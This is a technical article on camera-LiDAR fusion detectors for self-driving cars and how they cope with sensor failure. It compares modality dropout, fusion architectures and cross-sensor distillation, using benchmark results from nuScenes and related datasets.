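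A layer that combines camera and LiDAR channels treats a zero from a failed sensor like any other input. Suppose the layer scores a cell as 0.2 × (camera channel) + 0.9 × (LiDAR channel) − 0.5 and reports a car if the result is positive. When both channels are 1, the score is 0.6. If the LiDAR fails and its channel drops to 0, the score is −0.3 and the layer no longer reports the car, although the camera channel has not changed. In training, a zero in the LiDAR channel meant that the LiDAR had found nothing there. *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (Cha, Joo and colleagues, 2024) reports that Liu's BEVFusion scored 68.5 with both sensors and 0.2 with cameras alone.

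The Cross Modal Transformer (CMT), a detector by Yan, Liu and colleagues, avoids both problems. It turns the images and the point cloud into two lists of feature vectors, or tokens, and adds to each token an encoding of its place in 3D space. For a LiDAR token, that place is given by its cell in the top-down grid. An image token could lie at any distance, so CMT samples points along its line of sight and encodes them all. The detector starts with candidate positions spread around the car, and each candidate gathers information from the tokens through attention, a weighted average that gives relevant tokens more weight. The candidates do not come from LiDAR, and if a sensor fails, the detector just has fewer tokens to use.

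CMT nevertheless failed after ordinary training. Its mAP was 69.1 with both sensors, 48.7 with LiDAR alone and 0.0 with cameras alone.

The most likely remaining cause is the training itself. Training changes a network's parameters in proportion to how much they can reduce its error. Because LiDAR measures distance directly, the error in position shrinks quickly, leaving little to train the camera part of the network to estimate distance. The camera part instead learns to add detail about objects that LiDAR has already located. An experiment on CMT fits this explanation. Removing the LiDAR position encoding from its candidates lowered the mAP from 64.1 to 55.4, while removing the image position encoding lowered it only to 62.6.

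### Modality dropout

The usual remedy is modality dropout, which Yan and colleagues call masked-modal training. Each training step in CMT works as follows:

1. Take one recorded moment, with its camera images, LiDAR points and labelled boxes.
2. Choose at random what to keep: both sensors with a probability of 50%, only LiDAR with 25%, or only cameras with 25%.
3. Run the network on what is left and compare its boxes with the labels, which are the same in all three cases.
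4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the error.

More generally, if p is the probability of removing a sensor and q is the probability of keeping LiDAR when one is removed, then a training step uses both sensors with probability 1 − p, only LiDAR with probability p·q, and only cameras with probability p·(1 − q). CMT's figures correspond to p = q = 0.5.

In a camera-only training step, the network has no LiDAR distances, so it can reduce its error only by learning to estimate distance from images. The step also trains the layers that produce the boxes on incomplete input.

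After this training, CMT scored 70.3 with both sensors, 61.7 with LiDAR alone and 38.3 with cameras alone. The change in training procedure raised the camera-only score from 0.0, with the same architecture and recordings. CMT's native models scored 62.4 for LiDAR and 40.6 for cameras, so the transfer loss is 0.7 points when the cameras fail and 2.3 when the LiDAR fails.

Dropout also greatly improved Liu's BEVFusion, a detector that fills missing channels with zeros. When Yan and colleagues trained it with dropout, it scored about 68 with both sensors, 63 with LiDAR alone and 32 with cameras alone. The 0.2 it scored without dropout comes from a different reproduction of the model, but the difference is far too large for that to explain.

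### UniBEV: the same encoder for both sensors

BEVFusion did worse than CMT on cameras alone, which Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2023), in *UniBEV*, attribute to the way it builds its camera and LiDAR grids. LiDAR features already have positions, but camera features get theirs from Lift-Splat-Shoot (LSS), which estimates a range of possible depths for each pixel and spreads the pixel's features over the corresponding cells. The two grids may therefore differ considerably even where they describe the same car, and the part of the network that outputs the boxes has to handle both. UniBEV, a detector from Delft University of Technology, builds both grids in the same way.

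UniBEV starts with a grid of 200 by 200 cells around the car. Each cell has a query, a list of 256 learned numbers, and the same query is used for both sensors. For each cell, UniBEV takes several points at different heights above the ground. To fill the camera grid, it uses each camera's known position and optics to calculate where those points would appear in the images. It then samples image features around those places, using a form of attention in which the network learns where to sample and how much weight to give each sample. It adds up the results over all heights and cameras to get the cell's camera features.

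The same operations produce the LiDAR grid from a top-down map of LiDAR features, where calculating the position requires at most a change of scale. Both encoders repeat the process over three layers.

UniBEV then has to merge the two grids into one, and Wang, Caesar and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. Concatenation needs zeros when a sensor is missing. Averaging does not, because the average of one grid is that grid, but it gives a vague camera estimate the same influence as a precise LiDAR measurement. Their own method, Channel Normalized Weights, learns how much to trust each sensor in each of the 256 channels. For channel i, with camera feature C(i) and LiDAR feature L(i), the merged feature is

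F(i) = w_C(i) × C(i) + w_L(i) × L(i)

w_L(i) = exp(a_L(i)) / [exp(a_L(i)) + exp(a_C(i))], w_C(i) = 1 − w_L(i)

UniBEV learns the numbers a_L(i) and a_C(i) in training and keeps them fixed afterwards. If a_L is 1 and a_C is 0, LiDAR gets a weight of 0.73 and the camera 0.27, so a LiDAR feature of 2 and a camera feature of 1 merge into 1.73. If the LiDAR fails, the camera's weight becomes 1 and the merged feature is 1. The method is the same as averaging when the weights are equal, and when they are 0 and 1, each channel carries data from only one sensor, as in concatenation. After training, the LiDAR weights summed to 149.9 across the 256 channels and the camera weights to 106.1, so UniBEV relied somewhat more on LiDAR.

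During training, UniBEV uses the same dropout probabilities as CMT but discards a sensor's finished grid instead of its raw data. The table gives mAP on the nuScenes validation set. The two native models are UniBEV's own LiDAR and camera branches, each trained alone, and the BEVFusion baseline is Liang's. MetaBEV keeps BEVFusion's LSS camera encoder but replaces concatenation with several attention layers.

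| Model | Both sensors | LiDAR only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| Native LiDAR model | – | 57.8 | – |
| Native camera model | – | – | 36.9 |
| MetaBEV | 62.5 | 57.8 | 25.9 |
| BEVFusion (Liang) | 58.7 | 49.1 | 22.6 |

UniBEV beat both fusion baselines on every input, with its largest lead on cameras alone. The merging method probably doesn't explain this, since all three methods scored within 0.7 points of one another on every input, and concatenation reached 34.4 with cameras alone. The zeros seem to do little damage once the network has trained with them. Sharing queries between the sensors mattered even less, adding 0.1 to 0.4 points over separate queries.

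UniBEV's uniform design seems to have made it better at using cameras in general, not better at coping without LiDAR. When only cameras were available, MetaBEV scored 9.1 points below UniBEV, but most of that gap seems to come from MetaBEV's weaker camera encoder, LSS. Wang, Caesar and colleagues also trained a camera-only LSS detector, which scored 28.1, or 8.8 points below UniBEV's native camera model. MetaBEV scored 2.2 points below the LSS detector, and UniBEV scored 1.9 points below its own native model, so the two lost about the same amount in transfer. The comparison is approximate because the LSS detector is not an exact native model for MetaBEV.

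The MetaBEV comparison is shaky. MetaBEV's code was not public, so Wang, Caesar and colleagues rebuilt the model from its paper. Cha and colleagues list MetaBEV at 68.0 with both sensors, 63.6 with LiDAR alone and 39.0 with cameras alone. The camera-only score is 13 points higher than the rebuilt version's.

Part of this difference comes from data augmentation, which varies the training recordings, for example by pasting in extra objects. To make the comparison fairer, Wang, Caesar and colleagues retrained every model without it, which lowered all their scores. Liang's BEVFusion reached 58.7 in their test, while its published validation score is 69.6. Some designs may benefit from augmentation more than others, however, so the ranking could change if the models were trained with it.

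### How much of the drop is transfer loss

UniBEV's mAP falls from 64.2 to 35.0 when the LiDAR fails, a drop of 29.2 points. The native camera model's score of 36.9 splits this drop into the sensor gap and the transfer loss:

64.2 − 35.0 = [64.2 − 36.9] + [36.9 − 35.0]

29.2 = 27.3 + 1.9

When the LiDAR fails, UniBEV's accuracy drops by 29.2 points. The sensor gap accounts for 27.3 of these, and only 1.9 are transfer loss, the accuracy lost by using one network for every combination of sensors. When the cameras fail, the drop is 6.0 points, with a sensor gap of 6.4 and a transfer loss of −0.4. The transfer loss is negative because UniBEV was slightly better with LiDAR alone than the model trained only on LiDAR.

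This is a good result for a company that sells one car with LiDAR and a cheaper one without. The company could install the same network in both and lose about two points of mAP in the cheaper car, but the 27-point sensor gap would remain.

The 1.9-point loss depends on how good the native model is. In the same tests, a single-frame version of BEVFormer scored 40.9 with cameras alone, and UniBEV's transfer loss against that score is 5.9 points. The 1.9 points are what one particular architecture loses by having to work with every set of sensors, while the 5.9 points are what an engineer would lose by not installing the best available camera model.

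The loss also depends on how often the network trains on the weaker sensor alone. Wang, Caesar and colleagues removed one sensor with 50% probability during training and varied which one stayed. When LiDAR always stayed, UniBEV never trained on cameras alone and scored 3.0 when tested with only cameras. When it trained on cameras alone in one step out of eight, it scored 33.2. Doubling that share raised the score only to 35.0.

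The network needed much less LiDAR-only training. Without any, it still scored 45.5 when tested on LiDAR alone, and using only LiDAR in one of every eight training steps raised this to 57.8. This is more evidence that the network relies on LiDAR when it is available, since training teaches it to locate objects from LiDAR features even when camera features are also present.

### Training every combination at once

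Dropout shows the network one combination of sensors at a time. MEFormer, the detector that Cha and colleagues developed, trains on all three at every step. It uses the backbones of CMT and passes the same candidates through the same decoder three times: with both lists of tokens, with LiDAR tokens only and with image tokens only. Each pass produces its own boxes and its own error, and training reduces the sum of the three errors:

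total error = error(both) + error(LiDAR) + error(cameras)

A second stage of training adds a small module that combines the boxes from the three passes, giving more weight to boxes that lie close together. The module raised the mAP with both sensors from 71.3 to 71.5. In the single-sensor tests, which do not use the module, MEFormer scored 63.6 with LiDAR alone and 42.5 with cameras alone.

MEFormer shares CMT's backbones, so CMT's native models are the natural comparison. MEFormer beat both of those models. The next table splits each detector's drop the same way as for UniBEV.

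| Detector and training | Sensor removed | Drop in mAP | Sensor gap | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT, ordinary training | LiDAR | 69.1 | 28.5 | 40.6 |
| CMT, modality dropout | LiDAR | 32.0 | 29.7 | 2.3 |
| UniBEV, modality dropout | LiDAR | 29.2 | 27.3 | 1.9 |
| MEFormer, all combinations | LiDAR | 29.0 | 30.9 | −1.9 |
| CMT, ordinary training | cameras | 20.4 | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| CMT, modality dropout | cameras | 8.6 | 7.9 | 0.7 |
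| UniBEV, modality dropout | cameras | 6.0 | 6.4 | −0.4 |
| MEFormer, all combinations | cameras | 7.9 | 9.1 | −1.2 |

Training greatly changes the transfer loss but barely changes the sensor gap. MEFormer's negative loss means that it meets the standard that Kaicheng Yu and colleagues set, at least against these native models. This does not show that LiDAR data improved the camera branch, because MEFormer's decoder also processes every training example three times, and a camera-only model might also improve with a longer training schedule. Training MEFormer's camera branch alone for as long would test this.

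### Does the training weaken the model when both sensors work?

Training with dropout would be hard to justify if it made a model worse when both sensors work, which is most of the time. CMT's mAP with both sensors was 69.1 after ordinary training and 70.3 after training with dropout. The 1.2-point gain may be partly chance, but dropout certainly did not lower the score. UniBEV's results do not settle whether dropout hurts performance with both sensors, because every reported version was trained with it.

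However, in *Modality-Agnostic Learning for Radar-Lidar Fusion in Vehicle Detection*, Li, Park and colleagues trained a detector called MVDNet on a mixture of complete and missing radar and LiDAR streams. They found that it learned to use each sensor more separately and, with both sensors present, did worse than after ordinary training.

Their remedy, ST-MVDNet, uses two copies of the detector, a teacher and a student. The teacher always receives both sensors. The student also receives versions in which either the radar or the LiDAR is blank, and it trains to match the teacher's classifications as well as the human labels. The idea is that the student learns to reconstruct from one sensor what the teacher knew from two. After each step, the teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's:

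new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × student

Here α is a number just below 1, so the teacher is a running average of earlier students, which makes it more stable. Only the teacher runs in the car. Li, Park and colleagues report a 5% gain over the previous best method on the Oxford Radar RobotCar dataset.

Several differences could explain why dropout hurt MVDNet but not CMT. The Oxford dataset is small, with 7,071 training pairs, and most of its labels are interpolated between hand-labelled frames. Radar and LiDAR also both measure distance, so combining them may be easier to disrupt than adding colour to points the network has already located. No experiment has compared the two kinds of fusion under the same training, so an engineer who adopts dropout should test whether it hurts performance when all sensors are working.

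### MambaFusion and the missing yardstick

Detectors have become much more accurate since UniBEV. In *MambaFusion*, Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), of Qualcomm, report an mAP of 74.9 on the nuScenes validation set, compared with 64.2 for UniBEV. MambaFusion weights each sensor separately for every cell of its grid, based on factors such as the cell's distance and number of LiDAR points. It also uses dropout, but with only a 15% probability of removing a sensor.

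MambaFusion keeps 85.2% of its mAP without cameras (a score of about 63.8) and 67.3% without LiDAR (about 50.4). Without LiDAR, UniBEV keeps 55% of its mAP and MEFormer keeps 59%.

The reported figures don't show whether MambaFusion has solved more of the transfer problem than UniBEV. Narayanan and colleagues do not report native versions trained on one sensor, so we can't tell how much of the 24.5-point drop without LiDAR is transfer loss. If a native camera-only MambaFusion scored 51, the transfer loss would be less than a point. If it scored 60, the loss would be almost 10 points, much worse than UniBEV's. MambaFusion's high camera score may come from a stronger camera branch, which combines information from eight successive frames. Training the two native models would show how large the transfer loss is.

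### Adding a module to a finished detector

All of these methods require engineers to train the detector with missing sensors from the start. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) instead describes a module that engineers can attach to a finished detector without changing the detector's parameters. The module is trained in two stages of 12 epochs (passes through the training data), on recordings in which both sensors work.

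ModalPatch relies on streets changing little from one frame to the next. It stores the features of the last six frames for each sensor. If a sensor drops out, a small network predicts how its features would have changed since the previous frame and adds that change to the stored features. A second network then corrects the prediction with features from the other sensor. It also estimates how uncertain each part of the prediction is and gives uncertain parts less weight.

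Training on both sensors can help even when both drop out at once, which leaves a detector such as UniBEV with no input. Li, Ma and Li tested this case by removing each sensor from each frame independently. At a drop rate of 50%, a quarter of the frames have both sensors, a quarter have only LiDAR, a quarter have only cameras and a quarter have neither.

| Detector | Nothing removed | 50% removed | 50% removed, with ModalPatch |
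|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.5 | 46.3 |
| BEVFusion (Liu) | 68.7 | 27.7 | 31.4 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 27.2 | 44.2 |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 27.9 | 44.1 |

The gains are large, but the starting scores for some detectors look too low. MEFormer was trained specifically for missing sensors, yet it scored lower than UniBEV and barely higher than CMT. Averaging its scores over the four kinds of frame, (71.5 + 63.6 + 42.5 + 0) / 4, suggests it should score roughly 44. The same calculation for UniBEV gives 39, reasonably close to the measured 35.5.

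The way the test handled a missing sensor probably explains this. UniBEV has a built-in way to run without one. For the other detectors, Li, Ma and Li filled the missing data with zeros, but MEFormer was trained with the missing tokens left out. Much of ModalPatch's 16-point gain for MEFormer may therefore come from restoring an ability that MEFormer already had.

ModalPatch cannot make a detector good at using a sensor that it never learned to use alone. In another test, with only cameras and half of their frames missing, ModalPatch's prediction from past frames raised UniBEV's score from 13.5 to 24.8, but CMT's only from 0.02 to 0.17. That copy of CMT scored just 0.26 even with every camera frame, so it had evidently not learned to work without LiDAR. Li, Ma and Li acknowledge this limit.

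The random gaps in these tests are also short. If a connector breaks for the rest of the journey, the stored features soon consist entirely of the module's own predictions, and errors can build up from frame to frame. ModalPatch is therefore better suited to brief interruptions than to permanent sensor loss, which dropout prepares a detector for.

### An architecture that accepts any sensor is not a model that does

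Some detectors are said to work with any set of sensors, including *FUTR3D* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). It starts with candidate positions in 3D space. For each candidate, it looks up the matching place in the features of every sensor on the car, whether camera, LiDAR or radar, and concatenates those features. A small network merges the result, and the rest of the detector is the same whichever sensors the car has.

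FUTR3D did well with many combinations of sensors. It scored 34.6 with cameras, 39.9 with cameras and radar, and 58.0 with cameras and a simulated LiDAR of only four beams. The last score was higher than the 56.6 that CenterPoint, a standard LiDAR detector, got with all 32 beams.

But each of these scores comes from a different set of trained parameters. Chen and colleagues trained the LiDAR detectors on LiDAR. For cameras with LiDAR, they trained the two backbones separately and then trained the combined model for another six epochs, and they followed a similar procedure for cameras with radar. These are therefore native scores, and none of them measures a trained model with a sensor removed.

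FUTR3D's parameters cannot be reused unchanged across these sensor sets because the first layer of its merging network changes shape. The model produces 256 numbers per candidate object for cameras, 256 for LiDAR and 64 for radar, so that layer takes 512 numbers on a car with cameras and LiDAR but 320 on a car with cameras and radar. An engineer who changes the sensors can keep the code and perhaps the separately trained backbones, but has to train the combined model again.

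UniBEV and MEFormer go further, because one set of parameters works with both sensors or with either alone. But they were trained and tested with the same six cameras and the same 32-beam LiDAR, so when the LiDAR is missing, they still receive images like those they were trained on.

UniBEV's run without any camera-only training comes closest to testing a new sensor. The network trained on camera images, but always together with LiDAR, and it placed the features of both sensors on the same grid with the same queries. It scored 3.0 on cameras alone, compared with 36.9 for the native camera model, so a common grid was not enough to make a detector that had learned from LiDAR work on camera features. A company that has only LiDAR recordings cannot use modality dropout to prepare for a car with cameras, because the method needs camera images for training.

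## The case for letting one sensor teach a model for another

A company that records with LiDAR but sells cars with only cameras can use distillation instead of a network that accepts input from both sensors. Distillation trains a camera network to reproduce what a LiDAR network computed for the same moment. Supporters conclude that a car can use a model trained this way without carrying LiDAR.

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks. Engineers train a large network, the teacher, and then train a small one, the student, on the teacher's outputs as well as on human labels. The outputs contain more detail than the labels. Suppose the teacher gives an object a score of 4 for "car" and 2 for "truck", while the label is just "car". A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

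p(car) = exp(4/T) / [exp(4/T) + exp(2/T)]

With the temperature T at 1, the object is 88% car and 12% truck. With T at 2, the figures are 73% and 27%, which gives the student a stronger hint that this car looks a little like a truck. The student trains to reduce the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and its own probabilities q, which Sathyam and Li give as

KL = Σ p × log(p/q)

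The divergence is zero when the two agree. Distillation between sensors uses the same idea but gives the teacher and the student different data.

### How a LiDAR network teaches a camera network

Most methods compare the two networks on a bird's-eye-view grid, as follows:

1. Engineers train a LiDAR detector, or one that fuses LiDAR and cameras, on labelled recordings and then freeze its parameters.
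2. For each recorded moment, the teacher processes the LiDAR points and the student processes the camera images. Both place their features on a top-down grid.
3. A small extra layer resizes the student's grid, so that a given cell describes the same patch of ground in both networks.
4. The training program measures how far the student's features and predicted boxes are from the teacher's. It adds this to the student's ordinary error against the labels.
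5. Only the student's parameters change, and only the student goes into the customer's car.

In the simplest version, the error is

total error = detection error + λ × (1/HW) × Σ |L(h,w) − C(h,w)|

Here H and W are the numbers of rows and columns in the grid, and L(h,w) and C(h,w) are the teacher's and student's features in one cell. The weight λ sets how much imitation counts relative to the labels. The same approach can use a dense LiDAR to teach a network for a sparse one, as in LiDAR Distillation.

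The teacher's and student's grid cells have to correspond for the comparison to make sense, so *KD360-VoxelBEV* (2025) uses matching projections onto the grid for both models. Its student has a single 360-degree camera, and the student's grid is still coarser because its images contain no direct measurement of distance.

### Why copying every cell can backfire

Most of the grid contains no road users. A grid of 128 by 128 cells, each 0.8 metres wide, has 16,384 cells. A car of 4 by 2 metres covers about 12 of them, so twenty cars cover 1.5% of the grid. If every cell counts equally, most of the imitation error comes from road, walls and empty space.

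The LiDAR teacher's features also depend on things a camera does not measure. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RayD3D* that plain imitation passes on the point cloud's density and reflection strength along with depth. The student has to infer density and reflection strength from the image, which may interfere with learning to estimate distance.

Several methods restrict or weight the comparison. UniDistill matches the two grids only around labelled objects. It also matches the detectors' final output maps and the relations between features. The UVTR detector, described in *Unifying Voxel-based Representation with Transformer for 3D Object Detection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), compares features only at the positions of its 900 candidate objects. Its grid is three-dimensional, so the comparison also includes height.

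RayD3D uses the geometry of the camera. An object in an image must lie somewhere on the line from the camera through its pixel, so an error in depth moves the predicted object along that line, or ray. Suppose a car is 20 metres away. The teacher's features are strong at 20 metres and weak elsewhere on the ray, while the student's may be strong from 15 to 28 metres. RayD3D measures this disagreement with a KL divergence and uses it as a weight ω:

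imitation error = (1/HW) × Σ ω(h,w) × |L(h,w) − C(h,w)|

The student learns most from the teacher on rays where its own depth estimates are poor. All cells of one object get the same weight, and background cells get less. A second module takes the student's feature at the object's true position and five other student features from the same ray. It trains the student so that the feature at the true position is the most similar to the teacher's feature for that object.

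With a camera detector called BEVDet, the weighted imitation alone raised the mAP on nuScenes from 29.6 to 32.0, the second module alone raised it to 31.8, and both together raised it to 32.7. Ding and colleagues did not test the same imitation error with equal weights, so the benefit of the weighting itself is unclear. Restricting the comparison between the teacher and the student to objects does not always raise mAP. In their tests, UniDistill, which uses this restriction, left BEVDet's mAP at 29.6, although it raised the NDS from 37.4 to 39.3.

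### How much a camera detector gains

*PromptDet* (Guo and Ling, 2025) avoids training a separate teacher by adding a small LiDAR branch, with fewer than 2% extra parameters, to a camera detector. The network produces one grid from both sensors and one from cameras alone, and the same later layers process both. The camera grid is trained to match the grid from both sensors, using UniDistill's three kinds of comparison. The customer's car can then run without the LiDAR branch.

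The next table compares the student's mAP on the nuScenes validation set before and after distillation. UVTR's teacher is a LiDAR model, and its row uses the score of the coarser of the two versions. PromptDet's teacher is its own fused branch. RayD3D's teacher is CenterPoint, which scores 56.6 in the comparison by Li, Chen and colleagues. The last column gives the student's gain as a share of the original gap between student and teacher.

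| Method and student | Student alone | After distillation | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UVTR, one frame | 36.2 | 37.2 | 59.3 | 4% |
| UVTR, several frames | 37.9 | 39.2 | 59.3 | 6% |
| PromptDet, BEVDet | 27.7 | 30.1 | 50.5 | 11% |
| PromptDet, BEVDepth | 32.8 | 35.2 | 55.9 | 10% |
| RayD3D, BEVDet | 29.6 | 32.7 | 56.6 | 11% |
| RayD3D, BEVDepth4D | 36.4 | 39.3 | 56.6 | 14% |
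| RayD3D, small BEVFormer | 25.2 | 31.5 | 56.6 | 20% |

The students beat the native camera models, so their transfer loss is negative. But most of the sensor gap remains. Even the best students in the table are more than 17 points behind their teachers.

One reason may be that the native camera model has already learned a lot from LiDAR through its labels. Human annotators use LiDAR points to help locate objects, and their labels give each object's position in metres. A teacher that predicts the same positions mostly repeats the labels.

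Some of the gain also doesn't depend on LiDAR. Li, Chen and colleagues trained the same camera student with different teachers, using a quarter of the training data. The student scored 27.0 alone, 28.2 with a LiDAR teacher, 28.1 with a camera-only teacher that used several frames, and 28.8 with a fusion teacher. A larger image network helped more than any of these teachers: replacing UVTR's 50-layer image backbone with a 101-layer one raised its mAP from 33.3 to 36.2 when trained on the full data.

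Guo and Ling's experiments separate the effect of imitation from that of training on both sensors. With the LiDAR branch but no imitation, the camera-only score was 27.1, slightly below the 27.7 of BEVDet alone. With imitation, it rose to 30.1 when the training program prevented the imitation error from changing the fused grid. Without this block, the teacher also moved towards the student, and the camera score fell to 29.3 and the fused score from 50.5 to 49.4. Imitation is a disadvantage if the car does carry LiDAR, since the same network reached a fused score of 52.8 when trained only for fusion.

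LiDAR can also help before a detector's training begins. In the survey by Wang, Kong and colleagues, the largest such gain in camera detection comes from GeoMIM, which uses a trained LiDAR model to pretrain an image network and raised the mAP of BEVDepth from 46.6 to 52.3. ViDAR, which pretrains the network by predicting future LiDAR scans from past images, raised BEVFormer from 41.5 to 45.8. Both gains look better than most in the survey's table, but VisionPAD, which pretrains an image network without LiDAR, gained 3.9 points over its own baseline, so extra training on driving video evidently helps even without LiDAR.

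### When the test streets also differ

In these experiments the teacher and the student saw the same cities and weather, but a real company may record with LiDAR in one place and sell camera-only cars in another. *DualCross* (Man, Gui and Wang, 2023) tested a change of sensor together with a change of conditions. Its training data had labels, camera images and LiDAR from one set of conditions, plus unlabelled camera images from the test conditions.

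The task was segmentation, in which the network marks each half-metre cell of a top-down map as vehicle, road or lane marking. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap measure that KITTI uses for boxes, applied here to areas on the map. The teacher uses LiDAR distances to place image features on the grid, while the student has to estimate the distances but is otherwise almost identical. DualCross also trains a small network, called a discriminator, to identify which conditions an image came from, and trains the student to produce features that the discriminator can't tell apart.

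The table gives the IoU for vehicles. "Depth labels" means that the student learned from LiDAR distances directly, without a teacher.

| Training → test | No adaptation | Discriminator, no LiDAR | Discriminator and depth labels | DualCross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day → night | 6.7 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 17.0 |
| Dry → rain | 27.8 | 29.1 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Boston → Singapore | 17.6 | 13.0 | 19.0 | 20.5 |
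| nuScenes → Lyft | 19.9 | 22.5 | 23.4 | 24.4 |

The teacher added 0 to 1.5 points to the gain from the depth labels. The depth labels added 4.5 points in the transfer from day to night, probably because LiDAR gives the same distances in any light and so teaches the student to rely on cues that still work in the dark. Man and colleagues suggest that the gain in rain was small because rain affects LiDAR too.

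LiDAR did not always help. When a model trained on daytime data was tested at night, adding depth labels without any adaptation lowered the score from 6.7 to 6.4. Man and colleagues think the extra sensor made the training and test data more different. The low score of 13.0 in Singapore also makes LiDAR's contribution look larger than it is. Boston's recordings were all made in daytime but Singapore's were not, and adapting to the city and the light in two stages raised the score without LiDAR to 18.8.

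The tables include no camera model trained on labelled night or Singapore images, so none of these figures measures the full transfer loss. An IoU of 17.0 at night is much better than 6.7, but the predicted and true vehicle areas still mostly do not overlap.

### Image networks as teachers for LiDAR

Teaching in the opposite direction, from camera to LiDAR, can reduce the amount of labelling needed. Labelling LiDAR for segmentation is slow and expensive because every point needs a class, while image networks such as DINOv2 have already learned from huge collections of unlabelled pictures. If the recording car has both sensors, an image network can pass on some of what it learned to a LiDAR network.

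The method needs to know which pixel shows which LiDAR point. Calibration provides this, because engineers measure the camera's rotation R and position t relative to the LiDAR. A point P in LiDAR coordinates becomes

(x, y, z) = R·P + t

in camera coordinates, and the camera equation then gives its pixel. With KITTI's focal length of about 721 pixels, a point 2 metres to the right, 1 metre down and 20 metres ahead lands 72 pixels right of the image centre and 36 pixels below it. The program discards points behind the camera or outside the picture. It then trains the LiDAR network so that its feature for each remaining point resembles the image network's feature at that pixel. This stage uses no human labels. Afterwards, engineers train the LiDAR network on whatever labelled scans they have.

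Wang, Kong and colleagues collect segmentation results on nuScenes with different shares of the labels, where one percent is about 280 scans. All the results use the same type of LiDAR network and are scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU) across the classes, computed on points.

| How the LiDAR network started | 1% of labels | 10% | 25% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 30.3 | 56.2 | 65.5 | 74.7 |
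| BEVContrast, LiDAR only | 38.3 | 59.6 | – | 72.3 |
| SLidR, image teacher (2022) | 38.3 | 59.8 | 66.9 | 74.8 |
| OLIVINE, image teacher (2024) | 50.6 | 65.0 | 70.1 | 76.5 |
| LiMoE, image teacher (2025) | 49.6 | 65.7 | 71.4 | 77.3 |

With 1% of the labels, OLIVINE raised the score by 20 points, or 67%, which is less than Wang, Kong and colleagues suggest when they say the best methods effectively double the baseline. With 10% of the labels, OLIVINE and LiMoE did about as well as a model that started from random weights did with 25%.

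BEVContrast learns from unlabelled LiDAR scans without images, and it did as well as SLidR, an early method with an image teacher, when both had 1% of the labels. So the early image teachers added little beyond what a network can learn from its own sensor, though newer ones clearly added something. Even LiMoE, one of the newer methods, gains only 2.6 points when all the labels are available.

Mahendran, Priyasad and colleagues (2026) argue in *TOLiD* that LiDAR networks learn poorly from image networks partly because the two are built so differently. Their student model combines a LiDAR network with a transformer copied from the DINOv2 family. An image transformer divides a picture into square patches and computes a token for each. TOLiD combines the features of the LiDAR points inside each patch into a token and trains it to match the image teacher's token for that patch.

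Many patches have no LiDAR points, such as those showing the sky. TOLiD leaves them out with a mask M, which is 1 for a patch with at least one point and 0 otherwise:

patch error = (1/ΣM) × Σ M × d(student token, teacher token)

The distance d combines the two vectors' differences in direction and value. Like the foreground masks in LiDAR-to-camera methods, the mask excludes comparisons that the student cannot usefully learn from.

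TOLiD scored 53.5 with 1% of the nuScenes labels, compared with 50.7 for ScaLR, the previous best. With all the labels, it scored slightly lower than ScaLR, at 77.3 against 78.4. In a separate test that froze each pretrained network and trained only a simple final layer on the labels, TOLiD scored 71.7 and ScaLR scored 67.8, so TOLiD's features were more useful without further training. The car has to run an extra transformer but does not need cameras.

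Mahendran and colleagues also tested a frozen TOLiD, pretrained on unlabelled recordings from five datasets, on LiDARs other than the one that supplied the labels. Across four pairs of datasets, its average mIoU was 66.7, compared with 50.4 for a model trained only on the labelled dataset and 80.9 for one trained on the test dataset. Much of the gain depended on pretraining with recordings from the test LiDAR. With labels from nuScenes and testing on Waymo, TOLiD scored 70.6 when its pretraining included Waymo recordings and 58.4 when it did not.

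### Image teaching for LiDAR detectors

Results for object detection are less consistent. *CMDA* (Chang, Roh and colleagues, 2024) trained LiDAR detectors on nuScenes and tested them on Waymo and KITTI. During training, the LiDAR grid was also trained to match, at every cell, a grid computed from the nuScenes images. The table gives AP for cars at an overlap threshold of 0.7.

| Detector and test dataset | nuScenes training only | With image teaching | Trained on the test dataset |
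|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND, Waymo | 20.8 | 22.3 | 54.0 |
| PV-RCNN, Waymo | 25.9 | 28.6 | 59.1 |
| SECOND, KITTI | 17.9 | 37.2 | 73.5 |
| PV-RCNN, KITTI | 37.2 | 40.2 | 82.5 |

Three of the gains are between 1.5 and 3 points, and the fourth is 19. The large one came from a detector that was failing badly on KITTI and still ended 36 points short of the native model. CMDA's best scores are much higher, at 69.0 for SECOND on KITTI, but most of the further gain comes from self-training, in which the detector trains on its own labels for recordings from the new dataset.

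Chang and colleagues credit the image teacher with supplying colour, texture and appearance. The detector receives only LiDAR data during testing, so it cannot use colour then. The images more likely help it learn which shapes in a point cloud belong to cars.

### What a teacher cannot pass on

A student's output depends only on its own sensor's data. If two scenes produce the same image, a camera student must give the same answer for both, however good its teacher was. Write T for a teacher feature, I for the student's image and S(I) for the student's output. If training minimises the average squared difference between T and S(I), the best possible student is

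S(I) = average of T over all scenes that look like I

The remaining error is the variance of T among those scenes, and more training cannot reduce it. In the earlier example, a car 20 metres away and one twice its size at 40 metres produce the same image. If the teacher's feature is 1 in the cell that contains the car and 0 in the other, and both scenes are equally common, the best student outputs 0.5 in both cells. Giant cars are actually rare, so the student learns to favour 20 metres. The teacher has helped it learn which car sizes are common, but the student still cannot measure distance and will be wrong when a giant car does appear.

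UVTR's errors fit this account. The LiDAR teacher reduced the one-frame camera student's position error from 0.758 to 0.735 metres, while the LiDAR model's own error was 0.345. The student's speed error did not improve, going from 0.758 metres per second before distillation to 0.761 after, compared with 0.218 for the LiDAR model, which uses several sweeps. A single image contains very little information about speed. Giving the camera model earlier frames reduced its speed error to 0.510 without a teacher, because the extra images show how far objects have moved.

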